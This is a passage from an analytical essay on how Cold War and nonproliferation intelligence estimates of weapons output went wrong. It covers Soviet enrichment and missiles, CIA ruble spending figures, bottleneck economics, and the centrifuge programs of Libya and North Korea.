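But a site's electricity use does not show its purpose. Reeves estimated that another closed complex, near Nizhnyaya Tura, used up to 100 megawatts, but he did not know what it did. The U-2 photographs showed that it was a site for making and storing nuclear weapons. According to Bukharin, it had also enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then switched to assembling warheads.

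Analysts also cannot infer a plant's efficiency from its electricity consumption. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants, but was very uncertain how efficient the plants were and therefore how much they could produce. The analysts would have needed details of the equipment and its operation that satellites and studies of the grid could not supply.

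Later research gives an idea of how much this mattered. The enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the city now called Novouralsk, had a capacity of about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962, by Podvig's reconstruction. American diffusion plants are usually said to have used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that efficiency, the roughly 900 megawatts that the plant actually received would have yielded

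900,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,500 ≈ 3.2 million SWU a year

which is somewhere between 1.8 and 3.5 times the real figure. Neither Lowenhaupt nor Bukharin records what efficiency the CIA assumed. But an analyst who took American plants as the standard would have overestimated Soviet enrichment badly, even with a perfect measurement of the power.

The American estimates of the time look too high. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, analysts thought the Soviet Union had probably made the equivalent of 76 metric tons of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961 and would have made about 285 tons by mid-1966. Podvig gives the capacity of each Soviet plant at various dates. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, the plants could have done about 13 million SWU by mid-1961 and 39 million by mid-1966. At his overall ratio of about 211 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for roughly 60 tons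 and 185 tons. These rough figures generously assume that every plant ran full time and made only weapons material, so the American figure for 1961 was at least a quarter too high, and the forecast for 1966 more than half too high.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union was adopting a technology that would push such estimates the other way. Centrifuges need far less electricity than diffusion. A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges began work at Novouralsk in 1957, and a full-scale plant followed in stages, from 1962 to 1964 according to Bukharin and from 1964 to 1966 according to Podvig. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) found that by the time the Soviet Union had replaced all its diffusion equipment, around 1990, its enrichment plants used about a tenth as much electricity as before, while their capacity had doubled or tripled. Each SWU therefore took between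 a twentieth and a thirtieth of the electricity it had taken before.

The other visible signs were also misleading. Soviet engineers stacked centrifuges in several layers to fit very large numbers into the halls of the old diffusion plants. At Zelenogorsk, Podvig notes, the first centrifuges went into a building officially called the chemical purification plant. In either case, an analyst measuring floor space would have seen little new construction. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project, went home and patented a centrifuge design in the West. Soviet officials considered this theft but said nothing, so that foreigners would go on believing the Soviet Union used only diffusion.

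In July 1964 American intelligence analysts considered whether the Soviet Union might be using centrifuges. Bukharin quotes their conclusion that the present size of the diffusion complex tended to indicate that significant production by other methods was "unlikely". This was reasonable, since a country with a much cheaper method would be unlikely to keep building expensive diffusion plants, but the Soviet Union did. Zelenogorsk kept adding diffusion equipment until 1970, six years after its first centrifuges started, and one of the four enrichment sites still relied on diffusion in the late 1980s. Even in September 1969, according to *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a summary of another declassified document, American analysts treated Soviet centrifuge enrichment as experimental and speculative.

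The mistake mattered little in 1964, when the new plant accounted for at most 0.72 million SWU a year out of more than 4 million across the country. It mattered more by 1971, when Novouralsk had 4.88 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity and only 1.3 million of diffusion. The centrifuges used a twentieth to a thirtieth as much power per SWU, so they would have added just 13% to 19% to the electricity that the diffusion equipment used, while raising the plant's output almost fivefold. When Reeves measured the power supply to the same site in 1959, his margin of error was 15%, so the same method in 1971 could have missed nearly four-fifths of the plant's capacity.

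Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet stockpile only after the Cold War. In September 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, told a trade journal that the 500 tons of weapons uranium Russia was offering for sale were 30% to 40% of what it had. From this, NUKEM Market Report's *A view from the top* put the stockpile at more than 1,250 tons, compared with 500 to 600 in the best earlier estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported more than 1,200 tons, over twice the amount commonly believed. Podvig later calculated that the Soviet Union had produced 1,250 tons, plus or minus 120, which supports Mikhailov's statement.

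Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70% of the 400 million SWU that the Soviet Union performed up to the end of 1987, which leaves 120 million for diffusion. Used entirely for weapons uranium, that would have made about 570 tons, in the middle of the range that outsiders believed. An analyst who overlooked the centrifuges could therefore have reached the accepted figure by sensible reasoning, and that could explain the whole shortfall. The match may be a coincidence, though. Neither news report explains how the earlier estimates were made, and by 1993 the people making them were not necessarily counting diffusion plants.

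Finding the centrifuges would not have been enough to estimate weapons production, either. Podvig estimates that about 107 million SWU went to fuel for power reactors, including exports to Western Europe, and about 29 million to naval and research reactors. That left 264 million SWU, or 66% of the total, available for weapons. An analyst who knew the full 400 million but assumed that all of it went into bombs would have estimated about 1,900 tons, 50% more than the Soviet Union made. After demand collapsed, capacity was no longer a guide even to total enrichment. Bukharin says the plants ran at only slightly over half of capacity in the early 1990s.

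### More rubles for the same weapons

Money might seem a way around all this, since every reactor, tank and bomber has to be paid for, whatever technology it uses. However, the CIA could not read Soviet military spending from the published budget. CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers prepared for the White House, calls the one official figure "patently false". The agency built its own figure from the bottom up, using what it called the building-block or direct-costing method. Analysts estimated how many soldiers, tanks, missiles and ships the Soviet Union had or was buying, multiplied each quantity by an estimated price in rubles, and added up the results:

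defense spending = sum of (quantity of each item × its price)

Analysts estimating Soviet military spending worked in the opposite direction from a capacity estimate, starting with evidence about weapons and forces and working back to their cost. They wanted a total in rubles so that they could calculate the military's share of Soviet national product. The 1985 papers state that costs do not measure military capability, and that anyone judging capability should count the weapons and study how the Soviets would use them.

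The totals were still useful for testing forecasts. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren describes how the agency's economists used the totals in the 1950s and 1960s to check whether the Soviet Union could afford the forces that other analysts expected. In one case they objected that forecasts of fighter and air-defense missile numbers were unrealistically high, because building that many would have slowed the growth of heavy industry and required a far larger electronics industry than anyone expected.

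In May 1976 the CIA announced that its ruble figures had been much too low. Noren gives the old and new estimates.

| | Earlier estimate | 1976 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 (billion rubles) | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975 (billion rubles) | 34 | 55–60 |
| Growth per year, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national product | less than 8% | 11–13% |

Both sets of spending figures use 1970 prices, so inflation between 1970 and 1975 does not explain the difference. The share depends on whether the American definition of defense or the broader Soviet one is used. Popular accounts often give the earlier share as 6% to 8%, which is consistent with Noren's figure.

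About 90% of the increase in the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending came from what the agency called "changes in our understanding of ruble prices and costs". For 1975, taking the middle of the new range, the estimate rose by 23.5 billion rubles. Higher prices and costs accounted for about 21 billion of that, and other changes, such as the discovery of larger programs, for only some 2.4 billion. The CIA said that the revision did not affect its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces, although a reader who saw only the new totals might have concluded that the Soviet Union had far more weapons than the agency had thought.

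To simplify what had happened, suppose analysts have counted 1,000 new tanks and believe that each costs 100,000 rubles, so they estimate spending of 100 million rubles. They then learn that a tank costs 160,000 rubles and raise the estimate to 160 million. The army still has 1,000 tanks, but an outsider who knew only the new total and still used the old price would infer 1,600.

Higher prices implied lower efficiency because the CIA had not raised its estimate of the whole Soviet economy to match. If the military took about 12% of national product rather than 7%, and got the same forces for it, then Soviet industry was using more labor, steel and machine time for each weapon than the CIA had assumed. This conclusion depends on ruble prices bearing some relation to real costs. Officials set those prices, so a higher price might partly reflect an accounting rule. The 1985 papers include the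 same qualification about Soviet prices.

The revision could be read in two opposite ways, though neither reading follows from the ruble figures alone. The Soviet leaders were evidently willing to give up more for their military than Americans had believed, which suggested determination. But each further tank or missile would also cost the civilian economy more, which suggested that they would find it harder to expand their forces.

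The change damaged the estimates' reputation in Washington. Noren quotes a Defense Department official, David Chu, on the growing distrust of the spending figures, especially the share of national product. Distrust grew even as better satellites and other technical means greatly improved the CIA's knowledge of Soviet forces and made its weapons counts more reliable.

The agency also estimated, in dollars, what it would have cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet effort. The 1976 revision hardly changed this estimate, because learning that a tank took more rubles did not alter what an American factory would charge to build it. The dollar figure therefore came closer to measuring the size of Soviet forces, but it depended on American costs. A pay rise for American soldiers would have raised the estimated cost of the Soviet army even if that army had not grown.

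The CIA also misjudged the trend in Soviet defense spending. Until 1982 it forecast that spending would keep rising by 4% to 5% a year, because its analysts had concluded that the programs under way would need more money. They then reviewed their figures and found that weapons purchases had been level since about 1976. The 1985 papers suggest several reasons, including technical trouble with new weapons, transport bottlenecks and deliberate decisions in Moscow.

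But a level budget still buys new weapons every year. Between 1976 and 1983, during this supposed pause, the Soviet Union acquired 1,100 intercontinental missiles, about 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks.

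## Why the scarcest input limits output

The CIA cited transport bottlenecks as one explanation for why Soviet weapons purchases stayed level after 1976. A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply, and it limits output however plentiful the others are. A factory with enough steel and workers for 100 tanks a month will deliver only 20 if the railroad brings it 20 engines. An outsider who measures only the steel will expect five times as many tanks as the factory delivers.

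The simplest formula for this assumes that a product takes its inputs in fixed proportions:

output = min(K ÷ k, L ÷ l, M ÷ m)

K, L and M are the amounts of three inputs that the producer has. The lowercase letters are the amounts of each that one unit of output requires, and "min" means the smallest of the three results.

Suppose a workshop needs one frame, two wheels and three hours of a mechanic's time for each bicycle. This month it has 500 frames, 3,000 wheels and 900 hours of labor, so it can make

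min(500 ÷ 1, 3,000 ÷ 2, 900 ÷ 3) = min(500, 1,500, 300) = 300 bicycles

An outsider who counted the wheels delivered to the workshop would estimate an output of 1,500 bicycles. Another 1,000 wheels would raise that estimate by 500 but would not increase the number of bicycles made. Doubling the number of mechanics would raise output, but only to 500 bicycles rather than 600, because the workshop would run out of frames.

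The number of wheels gives a valid upper limit on output but, like the size of the soft-drinks plant's warehouse, is a poor guide to how much is actually produced. The shortage of mechanics appears as low utilization in the chain from capacity to output, since the workshop uses only 600 of its 3,000 wheels.

Outsiders are likely to count the plentiful input because it is usually the easiest to see. A producer that can buy wheels cheaply may stock up on them, and it has less reason to hide an ordinary purchase than an illegal one.

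An analyst who estimates each input correctly on average can still overestimate output. Suppose a product needs two inputs, and each is equally likely to be enough for 50 units or for 150, independently of the other. The program makes 150 units only if it has the larger amount of both, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it makes 50, so average output is 75. An analyst who relied on the average for each input would estimate 100. With five such inputs, average output is about 53. In practice, managers do better because they buy more of whatever runs short, but a secret program can't always do so.

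### When one input can replace another

Producers can often substitute one input for another, at least in part. A workshop short of mechanics might buy a machine that fits tires. Economists describe the possibilities for two inputs with a more general formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, and K and L are the amounts of the two inputs, often machines and labor. All three are measured relative to a starting point at which each equals 1. K has weight a, between 0 and 1, and L has weight 1 − a. At the starting point, a 1% rise in K raises output by about a%. The number r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input replaces the other.

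The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how far producers shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5 and labor becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines, a cost-minimizing producer will use about 5% more machines per worker. As r approaches negative infinity, the elasticity approaches zero and the formula approaches fixed proportions. At r = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. At r = 0 the exponent 1/r is undefined, so economists use the formula's limit, K^a × L^(1−a), which has an elasticity of 1.

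Now give the inputs equal weights, so that a = 0.5, and multiply K by ten while L stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = [0.5 × 10⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1⁻¹]⁻¹ = 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8

The result depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | r | Output if K rises tenfold | Output if K rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very negative | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
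| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

If K rises tenfold while L stays fixed, an outsider who assumes that output also rose tenfold will overestimate it by a factor of 5.5 at an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity, output can never more than double, however large K becomes. Even if the inputs are perfect substitutes, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.8 because L hasn't grown.

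An analyst can learn very little about the elasticity from small changes in K. If K rises by 10% instead of tenfold, output rises by 4.8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 5% with perfect substitutes. The analyst could not tell these cases apart in ordinary production data, but would need to know which one holds to forecast the result of a large buildup. Economists find it hard to determine the elasticity between computing power and researchers in AI research for the same reason.

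Substitution usually becomes easier with time. A factory that loses its welders can't replace them this week, but in five years it can train new ones or redesign the product. Similarly, the Soviet Union replaced its diffusion equipment for enriching uranium with centrifuges, which cut the electricity needed per unit of enrichment by at least 95%. A correct estimate of today's bottleneck may therefore be a poor guide to output ten years later.

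### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya never enriched any uranium, although it bought parts for thousands of centrifuges. Its supplier was a black-market network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had helped develop his country's enrichment program. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) gives the history. Khan first offered to sell Libya the technology in 1984, but a senior Libyan official judged that it required more science and industry than the country had. Libya made a deal with Khan's network several years later. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and components for 200 more. In 2000 it received two of a more advanced type and ordered 5,000 like them, then raised the order to 10,000.

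Very few of these machines ever ran. Libya told the IAEA that it had completed its first successful test of a single older centrifuge by October 2000. Its engineers then began to install three groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None of the groups was complete by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment to another site for security. Libya said it had used no uranium in any test.

Components for the advanced machines began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. A year later Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), inspectors found the components still in unopened boxes in January 2004, and the deliveries included no rotating parts. Libya had no complete advanced centrifuges apart from the two samples.

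The network may not have been able to supply the missing parts. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* notes that the rotating parts were harder to make than the others and the network seems to have had trouble finding a workshop for them. Some of the plant's other equipment had not left the factory. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that police who raided a factory outside Johannesburg found a two-story processing system for 1,000 centrifuges, packed in 11 freight containers for shipment to Libya.

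Libya had plenty of uranium ore concentrate, having imported 2,263 tons between 1978 and 1981. But centrifuges need uranium as a gas, and Libya had only about two tons of the compound they use. The equipment it ordered to make more never arrived, and its scientists asked again in 1995 without success. The plant it had bought for other stages of uranium processing came without instructions for assembly or operation.

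Libya had no rotating parts for its main centrifuge order. Under fixed proportions, output is zero if any essential input is zero, and the general formula also gives zero whenever the elasticity of substitution is 1 or less. An analyst who had counted the uranium or the boxes of centrifuge parts would have estimated a large output.

The older machines are better evidence of a lasting bottleneck than that order, since Libya had 20 complete ones for more than six years and never finished a working group of them. Libya also told the IAEA that its staff had received no practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges, though they had studied supporting skills such as welding and quality control. The order is weaker evidence because Libya gave up the program only a year after deliveries began. With more time, the network might have found a workshop to make the parts, or Libya might have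 learned to make them itself, since it had acquired a precision machine shop in late 2001 to support the centrifuge program.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this." That may be a little harsh, because they got individual machines to spin, and the same article reports that a United Nations embargo had kept their equipment in a Dubai warehouse for years.

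### What North Korea's purchases could show

American analysts couldn't inspect equipment in North Korea as inspectors had in Libya, and they had already made one embarrassing mistake there. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019) says that in 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. The next year, North Korea let American inspectors into the site in exchange for food aid. They found neither a reactor nor a plutonium separation plant, and concluded that the site was unsuitable for either. Froscher, a retired CIA analyst, thinks the Defense Intelligence Agency's firm belief in a hidden program probably contributed to the error.

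The evidence for a secret enrichment program was better. In the late 1990s American officials learned that North Korea was trying to buy equipment it could use to enrich uranium, though they could not tell how far the work had gone. The Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* reports that a National Intelligence Estimate in June 2002 mentioned a growing belief that North Korea had at least a research project. A month later the United States obtained intelligence that North Korea was buying far more centrifuge components than before. By September the intelligence agencies had concluded that North Korea had begun a production program.

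In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year when fully operational, perhaps as soon as mid-decade. Albright (2007) reports in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* that officials told the press North Korea could finish the plant by the end of 2003 and then make enough for up to six weapons a year.

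The estimate, a forecast of uranium that North Korea might produce years later, soon affected policy and helped set off a crisis in which North Korea quickly obtained plutonium. In October 2002 an American delegation had confronted North Korea over enrichment, and the United States then persuaded its partners to stop the fuel oil shipments promised under a 1994 agreement. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, by the end of June 2003, had recovered enough plutonium from stored fuel for four or five weapons. Froscher argues that the 1994 agreement was already in serious trouble, so the enrichment dispute was not the only cause.

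Albright, a physicist who led the Institute for Science and International Security, interviewed officials from four countries about the 2002 estimate and concluded that its most important evidence was North Korea's effort to buy thousands of aluminum tubes from Germany and Russia. Unlike the tubes at the center of a similar dispute over Iraq, these matched a known centrifuge part. But they were easy to buy, and North Korea would also have needed parts that were much harder to get. Because North Korea's industry was limited, Albright expected it to look for many of these parts abroad, and he knew of no evidence that it had done so on a large scale.

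He gave several other explanations for the tubes. North Korea might have bought whatever it could and stored it, or bought the tubes for someone else. It might also have prepared to build a large plant and then stopped. He accepted that North Korea had the equipment for a small program of perhaps a few dozen centrifuges, but thought that a large plant probably did not exist. A European intelligence official had told him in late 2004 that a large program was unlikely to surprise them.

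American officials were also becoming less certain. In early 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior intelligence official for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had been acquiring what it needed for a "production-scale program," but only "mid-confidence" that the program still existed (KPBS, 2007). After members of Congress complained, he explained that the agencies were not revising their 2002 judgment, according to Space War's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*. He had distinguished the purchases, for which they had good evidence, from what North Korea had since done with them. Later that year the Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that officials did not know where the program was and had become less confident about its scope.

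Estimates of the number of centrifuges varied widely. A former State Department official told the Arms Control Association that North Korea had probably imported enough components for 3,000 to 5,000 machines, and possibly as many as 7,000, but might have lacked some parts. In October 2010 Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan estimated from North Korea's foreign purchases that it might have 500 to 1,000 centrifuges (Kearney, 2010). They had found no evidence that it had bought the materials for a 3,000-centrifuge plant (UPI, 2010).

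A month later North Korea showed an enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw more than a thousand. His hosts said that there were 2,000 and that the plant was running. He could not verify that it was running, but he thought it either was or soon would be. He had visited the same building in 2008, when it was used to make reactor fuel.

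Hecker wrote that 2,000 centrifuges was well above his own estimate and those of most other analysts. His hosts said that the plant had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year and that they had set it up to make fuel for a power reactor. Hecker calculated that if they rearranged it to make uranium for weapons, it could produce up to 40 kilograms a year, which is usually considered enough for one or two bombs.

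The CIA had therefore been roughly right in 2002 about the size of plant that North Korea would eventually have. It had also been right to take the purchases seriously, which few specialists disputed. As Arms Control Wonk (2010) pointed out, the argument had been over the scale of the program, not whether North Korea wanted to enrich uranium. But the purchases were not enough to predict when the plant would be ready. North Korean officials said that they had started work on the hall in April 2009, several years after the CIA had thought a plant might be running.

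The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports Hecker's view that North Korea must have installed the machines at another site first, because it had set up the Yongbyon hall so quickly. He noted that Iran had taken about 20 years to buy, build and operate a plant of similar capacity. If he was right, the 2002 forecast may have been closer on timing than the date of the Yongbyon hall suggests, but the hall's discovery in 2010 doesn't confirm that another plant was running in 2005.

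Albright was right that the tubes did not prove there was a plant, and right to look for the scarcer parts. But he was wrong to conclude from the lack of evidence for those parts that North Korea probably lacked them. It could have bought them without anyone noticing, or made them itself. A State Department official had raised the possibility of domestic production in 2006, and Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010 that they had made every component at home. Hecker thought only a shortage of special materials and equipment would keep North Korea from building more centrifuges, but these were the inputs outsiders knew least about, and he had little idea how much of them the country could make for itself.

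### Two reactors that North Korea never finished

North Korea planned to make much more plutonium than it did. The reactor it operated at Yongbyon was designed to produce 5 megawatts of electricity. In the early 1990s it was also building reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. American analysts expected these two to make about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year together, compared with about 6 from the small one. The Congressional Research Service observed that any significant growth in the country's arsenal depended on completing the two larger reactors and on progress in enrichment.

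The 1994 agreement froze construction. When the agreement collapsed, North Korea restarted the small reactor but never completed the large ones. In 2010 an official at Yongbyon told Hecker that they had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap." Hecker saw cranes taking apart the 50-megawatt reactor, which had been close to completion in the mid-1990s.

A reactor that is 90% complete does not make 90% of its planned plutonium, because a missing part can stop the whole plant. An analyst who counted North Korea's unfinished reactors at their design power would have expected nearly 50 times as much plutonium as its small reactor could make. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, since North Korea had agreed to stop building in return for fuel oil and two foreign power reactors. By the time it was free to resume, construction had been halted for eight years.

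The enrichment plant also made it harder to produce plutonium, because North Korea had put its centrifuges in the building where it used to make fuel for the small reactor. Hecker learned in 2010 that the country had enough fresh fuel left for one more load. After that, the reactor would have needed a new fuel plant, so an estimate that assumed both the reactor and the centrifuges ran at full capacity would have been too high over the long run.

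### Skill as a bottleneck

Khan's network supplied Libya and North Korea with similar numbers of complete centrifuges, but the results were very different. Libya received 20 and never completed a working group of them. North Korea received about two dozen, according to Hecker's slides at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and ten years later it had a hall of 2,000. Libyans said they had received no practical training in running the machines, whereas North Korean specialists had trained at Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. Training was probably only part of the reason, because North Korea also had an experienced nuclear industry and about four more years to work with its machines.

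Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people gain through practice and can't easily pass on in writing. A cook may follow a recipe exactly and still spoil a sauce that an experienced colleague makes every day. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that biological weapons programs have been slow and expensive, and have rarely achieved the results their owners expected, however much they invested. She considers knowledge a more serious obstacle than materials, and believes that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily turn into the ability to make weapons.

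Organization matters because scientists learn much of their craft from one another. In an earlier article with the same main title, Ouagrham-Gormley examines how management, program structure and the social environment can help or hinder this learning. She finds the same constraints in large programs as in small ones, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that carried out terrorist attacks. Secrecy makes the problem worse because it limits whom scientists can talk to, which may keep them from learning what they need to know.

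The effect of secrecy is difficult to fit into either production formula. An analyst can enter the number of scientists as L, but twice as many scientists do not provide twice the skill if they can't share what they have learned. Poor organization can also reduce what a program gets from every other input, so it may look like low yield rather than a shortage. Secrecy is not always crippling. The Soviet plutonium workers who did not know how much they were packing into each box still supplied a very large weapons program.

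Skill can also be too convenient an explanation, because an analyst can always attribute a program's success or failure afterward to whether its people had tacit knowledge. The idea is more useful for forecasting if the analyst looks for evidence in advance, such as where the staff trained, how long they have worked together and whether they have built something similar. North Korea shows the danger of assuming a shortage of skill. Its older plutonium plants had equipment that reminded Hecker of American instruments from the 1950s, but the control room of its enrichment plant would have fitted into a modern American facility.

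The main objection to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is that new technology, including AI, may be removing the skill barrier. If machines and software can do work that once took years of practice, a program needs less skill for each unit of output, or can more easily replace skill with equipment. Past failures would then be a poor guide to what a program could now achieve. According to a 2024 summary of her views from George Mason University, where she teaches, she replies that new tools create new problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve.

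That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A tool that takes a month to learn still eases the bottleneck if it replaces a skill that takes ten years. Her reply also dates from January 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Researchers can't tell from the history of older weapons programs how much difference the newer tools make. They would have to compare what people with similar training can do with and without the tools.

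## When capacity is left idle, held in reserve or put to other use

A program may have every input it needs and still produce little, because its owners may leave a plant idle while they wait for a better design, keep it in reserve for a war, or use it to make something else. An outsider who sees only the plant or a list of its purchases may be unable to tell these cases from full production.

### The missiles the Soviet Union did not build

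Within months of the first successful test of a Soviet intercontinental missile in August 1957, American agencies were forecasting a large Soviet missile force. Parkinson and Potter report that in December the agencies thought the Soviets might be testing the SS-6 on a crash basis. The agencies considered 500 operational missiles a substantial program.

By August 1959, a panel of engineers and officers doubted that the Soviets were running a crash missile program. It had expected them to make 20 to 30 test flights after its last meeting, but they had made only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, though it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

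CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) gives the arithmetic behind the one-plant and two-plant forecasts. It assumes that production at one large plant would rise to 15 missiles a month and launcher construction to nine a month. By mid-1961 the plant would have made 230 missiles. Tests and training would take some of these, leaving 175 with operational units, 140 of them on launchers. A second plant, starting six to nine months later, would add 120 missiles by the same date but only 60 to the number on launchers.

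The drafters correctly saw that launch sites limited how fast the force could grow. Missiles made up only 10% to 15% of the initial cost of a working missile force. To have 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the Soviets would need up to 100 sites under construction at once. The drafters made no allowance for serious delays, though they acknowledged that such programs usually had them.

They also calculated the cost of each possible program. The one they thought probable would cost 11 to 16 billion rubles by mid-1961. Through mid-1963 it would average 8 to 10 billion a year, less than 1% of Soviet national product but more than half of planned investment in iron and steel. The largest program they considered, with 1,340 launchers by mid-1961, would cost 84 billion rubles by then. Cost was a reason to doubt so large a force, but it could not settle the disagreement among the agencies. The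 Air Force expected 640 missiles on launchers in mid-1963, while the main estimate was 350 to 450, and everyone agreed that Soviet industry could build the larger number.

To choose among the programs, the drafters had to decide what the Soviet leaders wanted. They calculated that destroying American bomber bases and other exposed targets with high assurance would take 225 missiles on launchers in 1961 if the missile performed well, and 470 if it performed badly. They then judged that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to deter an American attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent, and that 140 to 200 would be enough. The 1957 bomber forecast had also relied on a supposed requirement. Yet the CIA estimate also concluded that 50 missiles on launchers would be enough to threaten the 25 largest American urban areas, so leaders content with that threat did not need 140.

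The next full estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that little supported any of the competing figures except a few flight tests and "gross estimates of potential ICBM production capacity". The table shows the estimates for mid-1961, except for the September 1961 figures, which are for Soviet strength at the time.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate or CIA view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
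|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Toward 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | Between the services' figures | About 50 | About 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | Dissented |
| Actual number, mid-1961 | 4 | | |

The services disagreed about the same evidence. Bird and Bird point out that the highest figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large Soviet missile threat. The low Army and Navy figures were the most accurate, but those services competed with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy does not prove that they were more impartial.

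The Soviets waited because the SS-6, though a good rocket, was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and could not be kept fueled and ready, because its very cold liquid propellant could not stay in the missile for long. It also needed enormous support facilities at every launch site. Its successor, the SS-7, was smaller, used propellant that could be stored in the missile, and needed far less ground equipment. The Soviets deployed the SS-6 on only four launchers at a single complex.

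The analysts' best evidence that the Soviets meant to deploy the SS-6 was that they kept testing it and there was no sign of a replacement. But the rocket was also the main launcher for the Soviet space program, so it was worth improving even if few were ever deployed as missiles. The 1959 panel's agenda had included the possibility that some of the apparent missile tests were really for space vehicles. The Soviet missile plants had other work, so they were only partly idle.

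The Soviet Union eventually built a large missile force. A later estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), in Foreign Relations of the United States, put the intercontinental force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963, plus about 15 at the test range, and projected 205 to 235 by mid-1964. On those figures, the Soviets reached the 140 forecast for mid-1961 about two and a half years late. The wait for the SS-7 accounts for much of that delay. Technical trouble probably added to it, since the Soviets interrupted deployment in 1962, apparently because the SS-7 needed modification and the SS-8, another new missile, was not working well.

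Meanwhile the American agencies had badly underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe and other nearby targets. In February 1960 they forecast 250 medium-range missiles on launchers for mid-1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions for missiles of medium and intermediate range. Adding the two kinds of force together gives a surprising result:

| Launchers in 1963 | Forecast in February 1960 | Later count |
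|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental | 350–450 | 91 |
| Shorter range | 250 | About 675 |
| Total | 600–700 | About 766 |

The totals are only roughly comparable, because launchers for shorter-range missiles are cheaper, the 1963 force included a longer-range type than the forecast had covered, and the two counts are a few months apart. Still, the forecast was much closer on how many launchers the Soviet Union would build than on which missiles they would be for. The drafters had assumed that Soviet leaders would give priority to reaching the United States. In 1963 their successors still found it hard to understand why the Soviets had built such a massive force against Europe.

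### More factory space and fewer weapons

A generation later, American officials again pointed to the size of Soviet arms factories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* (1981) quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's foreword to a 1981 Defense Department booklet on Soviet forces. He counted 135 major military plants with over 40 million square meters of floor space, a 34% increase since 1970. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* gave a less exact count of more than 100 plants and about 200 major centers for weapons research and development.

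Floor space at Soviet weapons factories grew by about a third between 1970 and 1980, but the CIA concluded that weapons purchases had been level since about 1976. In a joint memorandum on Soviet military production from September 1989, which the CIA has since declassified, American agencies found that the Soviet Union had made fewer major weapons in the 1980s than in the 1970s.

The factories did produce weapons on a huge scale, as their floor space suggested. From 1975 through 1988 the Soviet Union made about three times as many tanks as the United States and about four times as many intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. CIA's *The Soviet Weapons Industry* put total deliveries since 1965 at more than 50,000 tanks and 50,000 aircraft. But it would have been a mistake to infer that production was rising as the factories grew.

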